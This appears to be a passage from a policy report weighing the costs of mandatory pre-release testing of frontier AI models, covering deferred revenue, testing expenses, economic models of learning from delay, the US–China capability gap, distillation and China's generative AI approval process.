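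FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) compares the same financial forecast run before and after the order. Its central estimate of Anthropic's annualized revenue in May 2027 stayed at $93 billion. The low end of its range for the company's market value fell from $750 billion to $627 billion, then recovered to about $720 billion once the government lifted the controls. These are one forecaster's estimates, but they suggest that investors had little reason to worry about 18 days of lost sales and good reason to worry that the government could switch off the company's best product without notice. Anthropic still went public, pricing its shares on 18 November, about four weeks earlier than FutureSearch's central forecast.

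### From two holds to a regular duty

A testing law would differ from these holds in ways that could reduce or increase the harm from delay. A known schedule would let a developer start the test while preparing the launch, which neither company could do in June. Customers would also have less to fear, because nobody has built a product on an unreleased model. If Nikkei is right that the threat of sudden shutdowns drove some firms to Chinese models, testing before release would not drive them away for the same reason, provided the government stopped pulling models after release.

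On the other hand, a law would apply to every covered model, year after year. In June, CAISI and the other agencies had two urgent cases, and senior officials wanted to settle them. Models in a routine queue would get less attention. Customers might also behave differently if they expected all new American models to arrive several weeks late. During a suspension that might end any day, it makes sense to use Opus 4.8 and wait. A permanent delay would give companies more reason to spend money on switching, and a few weeks of usage data from one summer can't show how many would switch.

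The Fable order also barred Anthropic's own foreign employees from using the model, so it could have slowed the company's research as well as its sales. No testing law needs such a ban, and a test that let the developer's staff keep working with the model would avoid slowing research in this way.

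## What does a week of delay cost, and who pays?

The holds of June 2026 had no clear effect on Anthropic's revenue, but a regular testing requirement could impose four costs. The developer earns money later, users wait for a better or cheaper model, somebody pays for the test, and everyone has to plan around a release date that may change.

### Deferred revenue

Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Nolan, or about $1.3 billion a week. Delaying one new model by a week costs far less than that, because the company goes on selling its older ones. It loses only the extra revenue that the new model would have brought:

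loss = weeks of delay × weekly revenue × increment

The increment is the proportion by which the new model would have raised revenue during those weeks. Developers don't publish it, so the two values below are assumptions and the results are only illustrative.

| Assumed increment | One week's delay | Four weeks' delay |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $65 million | $260 million |
| 20% | $260 million | $1.0 billion |

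The largest of these losses is about 6 percent of the quarter's revenue.

Anthropic's growth gives a rough upper limit on the revenue it would lose under a rule that made every model a week late. Its revenue rose 47 percent from the second quarter to the third, or about 3 percent a week. If new models had caused all of that growth, a constant one-week delay would have reduced each week's sales to the previous week's actual level, and Anthropic would have taken in about $500 million less over the quarter. The true loss is probably well below that, since some of the growth must have come from new customers for existing models.

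Lost revenue also overstates lost profit, because a company that sells less can buy less computing. Anthropic's operating margin was 15 percent, excluding share-based pay and charges for a donation program, so its other costs came to 85 cents per dollar of revenue. It would save less than that for each dollar of revenue it lost, because it would still have to pay its researchers and train its next model.

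### What users lose

A new model can save its users money while reducing its developer's revenue. When OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 in June, it described the mid-priced version, Terra, as competitive with GPT-5.5 at half the price. If Terra had come out a week earlier, a customer spending $10,000 a week on GPT-5.5 could have saved about $5,000 by switching. OpenAI would have lost that $5,000 in revenue unless the customer spent the savings on more OpenAI services. The developer's deferred revenue is therefore a poor measure of what users lose from a delay, and nobody has published a better one.

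Delay may do the most harm to people who defend computer networks. OpenAI judged the strongest version of GPT-5.6 to be better at helping people find and fix software flaws than at carrying out complete attacks. If that is right, an early release helps defenders more than attackers.

A delay keeps a new model from attackers as well as defenders, so it harms defenders mainly when attackers already have another model that is about as good. Staged access reduces the harm by letting some defenders start early. But in June only about 20 organisations got GPT-5.6 at first, and a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains open-source software is unlikely to be in such a group.

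### Testing and compliance costs

Running a model through a standard set of tasks is cheap for a frontier developer. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives a median cost of $163 for one run of SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems for agents to solve, and about $800 for testing one agent on eight benchmarks. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts a single run of SWE-bench Verified at several hundred dollars for frontier models, and a developer may need dozens of runs. Some tests cost much more, and *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) left Claude Opus 4.1 out of one benchmark because the run was expected to cost about $20,000. *The Price of Progress* (2025) warns that such costs make independent testing prohibitive for small academic groups.

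Attacking safeguards uses far more computing. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI set aside more than 700,000 hours of processor time, measured in Nvidia A100 chips, for automated searches for universal jailbreaks. At an assumed rental price of $1 to $2 an hour, that would cost $0.7 million to $1.4 million. Human experts and comparison groups could bring the total to perhaps $5 million, though that figure is a guess. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites estimates that training programs for this year's frontier models cost hundreds of millions of dollars each. At $5 million, testing would add less than 2 percent to the cost of a $300 million program.

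At the 5 percent increment, Anthropic would lose the same $5 million in about 13 hours of delay. The time a test adds can therefore cost a large developer much more than the test itself, so hiring more testers is good value if it shortens the wait. CAISI's annual budget of $15 million is less than Anthropic would lose from a two-day delay to one model.

The best-known compliance estimates are for other kinds of rules. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that bringing some AI systems into line with the EU AI Act costs up to €400,000 and adds up to 17 percent to development costs. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) repeats the €400,000 figure. The €400,000 and 17 percent figures fit the same project only if it cost about €2.4 million to develop, far less than a frontier model costs.

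The American Enterprise Institute's (AEI) *The hidden price tag of California’s AI oversight bill* used four language models to estimate the cost of AB 1018, a bill that extends to ordinary business software. The estimates ranged from $2 million to $6 million per firm over ten years. Anthropic takes in $6 million in less than an hour. Another AEI post, *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, calls compliance estimates "notoriously unreliable". The AB 1018 figures are weak evidence about the cost of testing frontier models because they are chatbot guesses about a different law.

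### The cost of not knowing the date

Suppose one test always takes four weeks, while another takes two weeks nine times out of ten and ten weeks otherwise. The second averages less than three weeks, but a developer might still prefer the first, because with the second it couldn't safely promise customers a launch in less than ten weeks.

A launch also needs computing capacity. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss of $567 million mainly on computing bought under short-term commitments, which costs significantly more than capacity under its multi-year deals. A developer that doesn't know when it may launch has to choose between paying for capacity it can't yet use and buying it late at the higher short-term price.

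### A fixed delay or a growing one

Delay accumulates from one model to the next only if the test also slows development. Let D be the added delay for each model, and let f be the share of D that the next model loses in development. The nth model is then late by

D × (1 + (n − 1)f)

With a four-week delay, the results are as follows. OpenAI has lately released about six models a year.

| Share of the delay that slows the next model | First model | Sixth model | Twelfth model |
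|---|---|---|---|
| None (f = 0) | 4 weeks late | 4 weeks late | 4 weeks late |
| A quarter (f = 0.25) | 4 weeks late | 9 weeks late | 15 weeks late |
| All (f = 1) | 4 weeks late | 24 weeks late | 48 weeks late |

Nobody has measured f, which could be above zero for several reasons.

A developer that loses revenue to a delay might train its next model later. This is unlikely at Anthropic, which had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. The largest loss in the revenue example, $1.0 billion, is 0.7 percent of that. A delay could seriously harm a startup that depends on its first sales to raise money.

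Delaying a release postpones feedback from most users, but a small preview group can provide some of it. OpenAI, for example, planned to use feedback from the GPT-5.6 preview to reduce the number of harmless requests its safeguards blocked. People continue to use the previous model in the meantime. There is little public evidence that a few weeks without mass feedback slows the training of a successor.

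The most plausible way for delay to accumulate is through limits on internal use, because developers use their newest models to help build the next ones. When OpenAI restricted its own work on Astra in August, it reported great cost and delays to its research. The risk is therefore greatest under the rules some safety researchers want, which would make developers wait before using a model internally.

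A mandatory test can also make a model worse without delaying its release. In *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, Qi (2026) analyzes two companies racing to release, where the first gets the larger share of the market. When Qi adds a compulsory waiting period during which neither company may improve the model it has submitted, both submit earlier. If the wait is shorter than the time they would have spent on development, they release a less finished model on the same date as before.

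In Qi's analysis, any such wait leaves society worse off, while a well-chosen minimum quality standard benefits it. But Qi assumes that better models are always safer and that the waiting period reveals nothing, whereas a real test is supposed to find faults. The harm from waiting would shrink or disappear if developers could repair the model during the review, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6.

### Which developers lose ground

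A rule that covers every American developer leaves their ranking mostly unchanged. If two companies planned to launch on 1 March and 10 March and both have to wait four more weeks, the first is still nine days ahead. Neither loses customers to the other's new model while it waits, so the smaller increment in the revenue example probably fits a general rule better than the larger one, which fits a hold on a single company.

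A compulsory test can change which company launches first if one had planned to test less than the other. Suppose company A finishes a model on 22 February and plans to test it for one week and launch on 1 March. Company B finishes on 10 February and plans to test for four weeks and launch on 10 March. A compulsory four-week test delays A to 22 March and doesn't delay B, so B launches first. A loses only the lead it had gained by testing less, though it would call this unfair. A change caused by a queue for testers would be harder to defend, because the order could then depend on whose model the testers took first.

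Fixed costs take a larger share of a small developer's revenue. A $5 million test is 0.03 percent of Anthropic's quarterly revenue, but a quarter of the annual revenue of a company with $20 million in sales. Delay can cost a newcomer even more than fees. A company waiting to launch its first model has no older one to sell, so it loses all the revenue it would have earned during the delay and still has to pay salaries.

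Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that only about five to eight companies are large enough for SB 53's heavier duties, so a similar revenue threshold would spare small developers. A threshold based on computing power would also exempt most startups, because training a model with 10^26 operations costs around $100 million, according to an estimate cited in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025). A company that can afford the training can probably afford the test. The two thresholds differ for a well-funded newcomer with few sales, which a revenue threshold would exempt even if its model were as dangerous as any other.

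### Is it worth waiting to learn?

Suppose a four-week delay to one model cost developers and users $1 billion in total. A test with a 1 percent chance of preventing a disaster would justify the delay if the disaster would have cost more than $100 billion. With a 10 percent chance, the threshold falls to $10 billion. Economists have studied the related question of whether people learn enough by waiting to justify delaying the use of a new technology.

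Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy that can switch from an old technology to a new one, sector by sector. The new one grows faster but may turn out to be disastrous, and some sectors that have adopted it can't go back. In the simplest case, a sector should switch when

N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g) + (d − 1)N/(ρ − G)]

N and O are the output from the new and old technologies, and G and g are their respective growth rates. μ is the chance that a disaster is coming at all, λ is how quickly it would arrive, η is the chance that the sector can't switch back, d is the damage as a multiple of the new technology's output, and ρ is the rate at which people discount the future. The left side is what the sector gains now by switching, and the right side is what it can expect to lose.

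As years pass without a disaster, the estimated chance of one (μ) falls and more sectors should adopt the technology. In a numerical example with a 20 percent initial chance of disaster, an average of 20 years until it arrives, and damages of one to five times output, full adoption takes about 40 years. It takes almost 60 years if the new technology grows faster, because the damage grows with the technology's abilities.

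This supports caution about AI in general, but gives little reason for a four-week wait. With these numbers, four weeks without a disaster lower the estimated chance of one from 20 percent to about 19.9 percent. A short delay is worthwhile only if testers use it to learn much faster than they would by just waiting.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. They acknowledge that faster adoption could be best if regulation or something else prevented misuse. When the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

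Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption about learning, that people discover harm only by using AI. His analysis has two periods. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period but, with a probability of 30 percent, also does damage of 4, and that a benefit in the second period counts for 0.9 of one in the first. (These numbers are invented.) Someone who adopts fully expects to lose 0.2 in the first period, since 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2, but finds out whether AI is harmful. If people can then abandon it, the total is

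−0.2 + 0.9 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.43,

so they should adopt at once. If they can't abandon it, they continue to suffer a net loss of 3 whenever AI is harmful, and the total becomes

−0.2 + 0.9 × (0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3) = −0.38,

so they should not adopt it.

Gans's case for speed therefore fits closed models, which their developers can switch off, better than open-weight ones. But switching off a model doesn't undo a cyberattack that has already happened.

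The case for speed also depends on what testers can learn before release, which Gans calls "lab learning". He thinks it works when lab conditions resemble those outside, and less well when harm depends on how people change their behavior. Testers can find out whether a model writes working attack code, but not how it will affect students' motivation over several years. On this reasoning, mandatory testing is easiest to justify for dangerous capabilities and hardest for broad social effects.

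Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose using both kinds of learning. The regulator would allow immediate release when the risk is low enough, and otherwise require a trial with a limited number of users before deciding whether to allow full release. They assume that developers are more optimistic about harm than the public and that the regulator can't observe what developers believe. If developers and the public agreed about the risks, making developers pay for the harm they caused would work just as well as compulsory trials.

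Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, reach a similar conclusion when people learn both from use and from the passage of time. The safest policy against the worst case is for the regulator to cap how fast a developer may expand a technology, and to adjust the cap as evidence comes in. They assume that expansion is irreversible and that the developer doesn't bear the full harm. Under either proposal, some people can use a risky model while the regulator is still learning about it, so some of its benefits can come before the final decision.

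## Would weeks of delay change the American lead over China?

Assuming the United States leads China in public models by about seven months, releasing every new American model 30 days late would shrink that lead by about a seventh if Chinese developers kept to their own schedule. A 90-day delay would shrink it by more than two fifths. The reduction would be smaller if American delays also slowed Chinese developers, some of whom train their models on the outputs of American models.

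### How far behind are Chinese models?

Researchers usually measure the capability gap in months, by the age of the American models that the best Chinese model can match. Epoch AI, which has the longest series, put the average gap from 2023 to 2025 at seven months, with a range of four to 14. In May, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had evaluated by then, was about eight months behind. DeepSeek's own estimate, in its technical paper, was three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. UK AISI looked only at hacking skills and at open-weight models, which include nearly all the leading Chinese ones. It found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*).

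Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one index. For each day, it measures the gap as the time since the best American score was last no higher than the best Chinese score so far, counting scores within one point as equal. The gap therefore grows by a day every day until a stronger Chinese model comes out. When the series ended in December 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April.

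CAISI borrows its method from school exams. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question, and assumes that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

It finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, then compares the trend among the leading American models with the trend among the leading Chinese ones.

The choice of tests probably matters more than the formula. On the tests DeepSeek reported, V4 looks about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old at the time. On CAISI's tests, it is level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 matched GPT-5.5's 96 percent on one mathematics contest, but scored 44 percent to GPT-5.5's 78 on a private CAISI test of rewriting software in another programming language. CAISI's figure deserves more trust because CAISI fixed its list of tests before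 seeing the results, while DeepSeek could choose which ones to report, although CAISI belongs to a government that might like to find a large American lead.

Press reports often give the gap as a percentage, and the figures vary widely. In April, Caixin Global (2026) reported a gap of 2.7 percent, citing Stanford University's AI Index. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of 6 percent for June, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, gave about 3 percent in October. In December, the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, 28 percent below Claude Fable 5.2's 65. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026), a commentary by a Chinese AI entrepreneur, explains that Artificial Analysis had switched to harder tests in late October.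 The same Kimi model ranked fourth in the world on the old tests and twelfth on the new ones.

When all the best models score above 90 percent on a test, a large difference in ability can produce a gap of only a few points. Nobody can convert that gap into months of lead without knowing how fast scores on the same test rise.

Even researchers who agree on the tests can get different estimates of how many months China is behind. A Chinese model seldom scores exactly the same as an American one. As scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, researchers therefore have to decide whether to count from the next American model above it or below it, or to draw smooth trend lines instead. UK AISI placed V4's hacking skills between those of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. V4 was about eight months behind counting from GPT-5 and about five counting from Opus 4.5.

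Epoch AI's figures for early 2026 have the same problem. Epoch AI found that open-weight models were four months behind closed ones on average, or 8 points on its index. But it also found that the leading score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that rate gaining 8 points would take seven months. The newest American models had probably jumped above the long-run trend, so the models that Chinese developers were matching were recent but already scored well below the newest ones.

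The nine-month figure in late-2026 reports is a forecast. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes it to researchers at DeepSeek, who estimated in October that their lag of roughly three to six months could grow to nine if they completely lost the ability to train on American models' answers. Seven months is still a reasonable central estimate of the lag, and four to nine a reasonable range.

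### Public models are only one kind of lead

CAISI's comparison covers only publicly available models. The American lead in unreleased models may be longer. CAISI's May estimate left out Mythos, for example, which Anthropic was still withholding from the public and which may have been the strongest American model. Chinese developers have unreleased models too, but outsiders can't measure them.

A test before release would shrink the American lead in public models. It wouldn't change the lead in unreleased models unless it also slowed development, and it wouldn't change the lead in computing power.

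The United States trails China in worldwide use by some measures. Chinese models process most of the tokens on OpenRouter, and Minevich (2026) reports in *The AI ‘death zone’ is here* that people have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than a billion times. American companies do much better by spending. Minevich puts Anthropic's share of OpenRouter's tokens at about 12 percent and its share of spending at roughly half.

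People who worry about "the lead" may therefore be worrying about different things. An official who wants American companies to win export markets should care most about public models and prices. One concerned with military research should care more about unreleased models and chips, which a release delay affects much less.

### How much of the lead would a delay use up?

Let G be the gap in months and D the added delay. If nothing else changes, the lead in public models falls from G to G − D. The share lost, counting a month as 30 days, is:

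| Capability gap | 14-day delay | 30-day delay | 90-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 12% | 25% | 75% |
| 7 months | 7% | 14% | 43% |
| 9 months | 5% | 11% | 33% |

METR's doubling time can show how much a delay would reduce what public models can do. If the length of task that models can finish doubles every 3.6 months, a delay of D months divides the length of task the best public model can finish by 2^(D/3.6), which is about 1.2 for 30 days and 1.8 for 90 days. When the best public model would otherwise have been able to finish 24-hour tasks, it could finish 20-hour tasks with a 30-day delay, or 13-hour tasks with a 90-day delay.

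If Chinese models improve at the same rate as American ones, a seven-month lead means American models can complete tasks 3.8 times as long as Chinese models can. That ratio would still be 3.2 with the 30-day delay and 2.2 with the 90-day one. The effect of a delay would be smaller if AI were improving more slowly. If task lengths doubled every 7.2 months instead, a 30-day delay would reduce the ratio by a factor of only 1.1.

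The most important assumption in this calculation is that testing delays only the public release, while the developer's staff keep using the model and training its successor. If so, the lead drops once, from seven months to six, instead of shrinking with each new model.

It also counts the whole test as added delay. A 30-day test might have added only three days to GPT-6 Astra's release, or about 1 percent of a seven-month gap.

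The last assumption is that every leading American developer waits and no Chinese one does. Holding up one company's model would shrink the national lead only if that model would have been the best available. China also has its own checks before public release, which could delay its models too.

### The case that weeks matter

Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026, shows how close the race can be. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that the model beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the evaluator Arena's tests of front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website or program that users see. The model also placed above Opus 4.8 in Arena's broader text ranking, which is based on people's votes for the better of two answers.

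Fable 5 first came out on 9 June. If a testing rule had delayed it by 30 days, it would have come out on 9 July, still a week before Kimi. A 90-day delay would have moved it to 7 September. For the 53 days between Kimi's release and that date, Anthropic's best public model would have been Opus 4.8, which ranked below Kimi. A company or government choosing a model that summer could reasonably have concluded that China was ahead of Anthropic.

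Kimi did much worse at hacking, which Arena's voters don't test. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, in which Kimi reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. In a separate test with 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, the best American models ran code of their own choosing about 20 times on average, and Kimi never did. The two institutes used only a few tests and didn't estimate the gap in months. But their results suggest that 90 days of delay would have put Kimi ahead in everyday coding long before it put Kimi ahead in hacking, the ability that prompted the White House review.

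Kimi's success would do lasting harm to American companies if customers who tried it stayed. Minevich argues that they do, because developers build tools around the models they download, as they once did around Linux and Android. This is plausible for a company that has adapted an open-weight model to its own data. But Minevich also describes American firms choosing Chinese models "workload by workload" because they are cheap. A firm that can move one kind of work to Kimi can usually move it back, and a company that switched to save money would probably have done so even without a delay in American releases. To settle the question, we would need to know how many customers return when a better American model comes out, which usage shares don't measure.

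A stronger argument is that a company with a better model can use it to speed up its own AI research and pull further ahead. 祁 reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, probably mainly because Anthropic uses AI in its research. The Council on Foreign Relations also suggests the gap may be widening for this reason. 祁 thinks this effect will matter more than any ranking over the next two or three years, though he admits there isn't yet enough evidence of a lasting difference in speed.

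This is a good argument against tests that keep a model from the developer's own staff, and METR's figure allows a rough estimate of the damage. If Anthropic lost all its AI help for 30 days and fell back to its old pace, it would make only 30 / 1.9, or about 16, days' worth of progress at its current pace. It would lose 14 days. But a test would take away only the newest model, and the staff could go on using the previous one. If the new model made research 10 percent faster (an invented figure), they would lose

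30 × (1 − 1/1.1) = 2.7 days

for each test. At six models a year that comes to about 16 days a year, and this loss would accumulate. After three years it would be larger than the single month lost to a 30-day release delay.

If reports are right, the White House's unpublished framework may restrict employees' access to the model during its 30-day period. Opponents of a mandate have good reason to focus on that restriction. A rule that let staff keep working with the model would avoid almost all of the effect on the American lead, though testers would have to accept that the company was already using the model internally.

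### Chips matter more than a month

Supporters of testing can reply that developers train the next model while testers examine the last one, and that the American lead depends mostly on things other than release dates. The most important is computing power. Chinese developers can't get enough of it at home. The consultant Paul Triolo told Egypt Independent that domestic chipmakers can't supply the volume. American restrictions also make it harder for those chipmakers to expand. President Trump approved exports of Nvidia's H200, an older but still powerful chip, but by mid-2026 Beijing had given only some companies conditional permission to buy it.

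Chinese companies got around the shortage partly by renting American chips in other countries. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required Chinese companies to get licenses to use large overseas clusters, roughly those as powerful as 750 or more Nvidia H100 chips. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter who say Moonshot expects to go a year or more between major releases, up from six months, if it loses this access entirely.

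If Moonshot released a model every 12 months instead of every six, its newest model would be six months old on average instead of three. Moonshot would then be another three months behind on average, even if each new model were as close to the frontier on its release day as before. A 90-day testing delay would take the same amount from the American lead, so Moonshot's slower schedule would outweigh a fairly long American test, provided it took less than 90 days. This comparison favors the case for testing, because other Chinese companies might release models in between, and Moonshot may not lose all its access.

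Z.ai is already late with its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, which it had planned to release in November. The new rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later, and Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, instead. The News International also reports that Moonshot cancelled a $150 million deal for access to Nvidia processors in Indonesia.

Chip controls have not always widened the gap, though. Washington had been restricting exports for years when UK AISI found that open-weight models were catching up. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute thinks the controls slow Chinese expansion without stopping development, according to *US-Chinese AI model*, Observatorio Global UDLAP's summary of a South China Morning Post article. Moonshot suspended new subscriptions in July because it lacked computing power, but it had still built Kimi K3.

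Chinese companies have also learned to do more with fewer chips. CAISI found V4 cheaper to run than the most cost-competitive American model of similar ability on five of seven tests. So it would be unwise to count on the November rule to widen the lead before anyone has measured its effect. A large advantage in chips makes the lead longer, but a delay still uses up some of it, though a smaller share.

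### Would a later American release slow China too?

In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask what the gap would look like if the United States slowed down. They separate what Chinese developers produce with their own chips, talent and data from what those developers get from America through smuggled chips, distillation and other routes. If much of Chinese developers' progress comes from America, slowing American releases would slow them too.

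Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, describes an early example. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to further train an Alibaba model. They published the work in November 2024, two months after OpenAI introduced the first o1 models. Distillation can't copy all of a model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips, but it saves a developer from working out the answers itself.

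A Chinese developer can't distill a model it can't reach. Let c be the share of an American delay that passes on to Chinese models. The lead in public models then becomes

G − (1 − c) × D

A one-month delay would cut a seven-month lead to 6 months if c is 0 or 6.5 months if c is 0.5, and would leave it at 7 months if c is 1.

Nobody has measured c, and people disagree about how much distillation contributes. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026), a joint advisory from the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, calls distillation the core of six Chinese companies' strategy and says that it significantly shortens their development time. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and also credited engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anastasios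 Angelopoulos, who runs Arena, told The Information that Kimi K3 challenges the idea that Chinese models advance simply by learning from American ones.

Kimi's weakness at hacking is a small piece of evidence on the other side. The Decoder notes that it fits the accusation by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's models. Public Claude models refuse most requests for hacking help, so a company that trained on their answers would get plenty of good code and few working attacks. But Moonshot may have trained Kimi mostly on ordinary coding, which would produce the same pattern.

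The DeepSeek researchers' forecast is more useful because it includes numbers. If their lag is three to six months with distillation and would be nine without it, distillation closes between a third and two thirds of the gap. That would make it a major reason the gap isn't wider, though not clearly the main one. The forecast is an internal guess from one company that reached the public second-hand, so it is weak evidence. But the researchers know what they train on, which the American agencies can't know for certain.

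Even if distillation matters this much, c is probably well below one, because Chinese developers can keep training on answers from older American models while a new one is being tested. Delaying an American model would also take time to slow Chinese developers. Fable 5 was on public sale for only about 18 days before Kimi K3 came out, so Moonshot had little time to train on its answers, and delaying Fable would hardly have delayed Kimi. A rule that began tomorrow would at first reduce the American lead by the full delay. The US might regain some of that lead months later, when Chinese developers started work on models to be trained on answers from the delayed American ones.

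American companies are also trying to stop distillation altogether. Anthropic disclosed in September that it had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude that it linked to suspected campaigns involving Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. One person told Reuters that such safeguards contributed to GLM-5.5's delay. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes Chinese developers as losing chips and access to American models at the same time.

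If these safeguards stop distillation, supporters of testing will no longer be able to argue that delaying American releases also delays Chinese ones. They will have a better argument, though, because the American lead will be longer. By DeepSeek's figures, ending distillation would add three to six months to the lead, at least three times what a 30-day delay could take away. A government that wanted both testing and a long lead could accept the delay and focus on stopping distillation.

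### The conditions that decide it

Opponents of mandatory testing are right that a rule adding 90 days to every release would threaten the American lead while the gap is close to four months. The lead would shrink to about one month, which is shorter than the usual interval between OpenAI's releases. A single strong Chinese model could then overtake every model available to the American public. Opponents are also right that any rule keeping new models from the developers' own researchers for long would threaten the lead, because that delay could grow each year. Their case would be stronger if China obtained many more chips, for instance through large H200 imports.

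If the United States leads by seven months or more, a test that mostly overlaps with the developer's own and lets its staff use the model would shorten that lead only once, by days or a couple of weeks. It's hard to see how that would decide the competition when one export rule may double the time between a Chinese company's releases. Supporters of mandatory testing are right about this kind of rule even if distillation contributes nothing.

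In the harder case, testing adds a full 30 days of delay and the lead falls from seven months to six. An American company selling coding tools would lose a month in which its product was better than the Chinese alternative. For computer security, the loss depends on who can use the model during the test. Hospitals, banks and software companies would have seven months to repair their systems before a Chinese model of the same ability arrives if they get access on the day testing starts, but only six if they have to wait with everyone else.

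## Does China hold its own models back for testing?

China makes companies pass a government check before they offer a new AI service to the Chinese public. One consultancy puts the wait at three to six months, longer than the 90-day window Trump rejected in May. But officials mainly check political content, and the rules don't cover selling a model abroad or publishing its weights, the parameters that let anyone run it.

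### How a registry became a licensing system

ChatGPT's arrival in November 2022 convinced Chinese leaders that their companies had fallen behind, which led them to relax a proposed AI rule (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates and censors the internet, proposed that developers guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data and output, a standard nobody could have met. After scholars published objections and companies such as Baidu lobbied quietly, seven agencies issued a much milder version in July. The economy was weak, and the government wanted its companies to catch up. Fear of losing the AI race also softened Trump's order three years later.

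One change was to drop the requirement that companies submit a security assessment before serving the public. That requirement was in Article 6 of the April draft, which AGORA provides in English as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*. Article 17 of the final regulation, AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, still requires an assessment. It also requires companies to file their algorithms under a 2022 regulation on recommendation algorithms, which allows filing up to ten working days after launch.

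On paper, then, a company could launch first and register later, but in practice the CAC requires a second, much harder filing for generative AI before launch. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a study by Bit Wise for the newsletter ChinaTalk, reconstructs the system from official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024. One of the lawyers explained, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

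Scholars disagree about whether to call this registration or licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang reported that, according to lawyers, many companies now only register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan argued that regulators turned registration into something closer to licensing by refusing to accept a filing until they were satisfied with the model. The interviews support Sheehan, because officials get access to a model before launch and can keep it offline.

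This history supports David Sacks's fear that a voluntary American review would become compulsory in practice. Chinese officials turned a registry into a licensing system without changing the law's wording. American companies could challenge such a change in court more easily than Chinese ones can, but OpenAI didn't go to court when officials asked it to limit GPT-5.6.

### From self-assessment to approval

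A company that wants to offer its own model to the Chinese public goes through roughly these steps:

1. It files a description of its algorithm in the older registry, which is largely a formality.
2. It tests the model against a government standard and writes a security self-assessment. It also submits its test questions, its list of blocked keywords, its rules for labelling data and its user agreement.
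3. It gives the provincial office of the CAC test accounts, so that officials or their contractors can question the model. If they don't like the answers, the company adjusts the model and they try again.
4. The central CAC reviews the application.
5. The company receives a filing number, which it has to display in the product.

The standard behind the second step is TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), written by the national committee for cybersecurity standards. A national standard replaced it in November 2025, but the question banks that the consultancy Tech Jack Solutions described in May 2026 are the same size as before. The 2024 version set these pass marks:

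| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | To pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions on 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The third bank is a sensible precaution. Without it, a company could pass by making its model refuse anything remotely political.

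A model can give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 general questions and still pass. That error rate may be good enough for a regulator that wants to keep most chatbot conversations within political limits, but the same allowance would be useless for biological weapons, where one useful answer can cause harm.

One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company can't really fail, because it can always adjust the model and apply again. Some companies may spend a long time doing this. In effect, China has the strong form of mandatory testing, in which a model has to pass, but the test isn't about catastrophic risk.

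### How long approval takes

Tech Jack Solutions estimates three to six months for the full filing. Consultancies sell help with the process, so they have some reason to make it sound hard, and a large developer that has filed before may be quicker. For the older algorithm registry, the consultancy AppInChina gives a figure of up to 40 working days in *What is China’s AI Algorithm Filing?*

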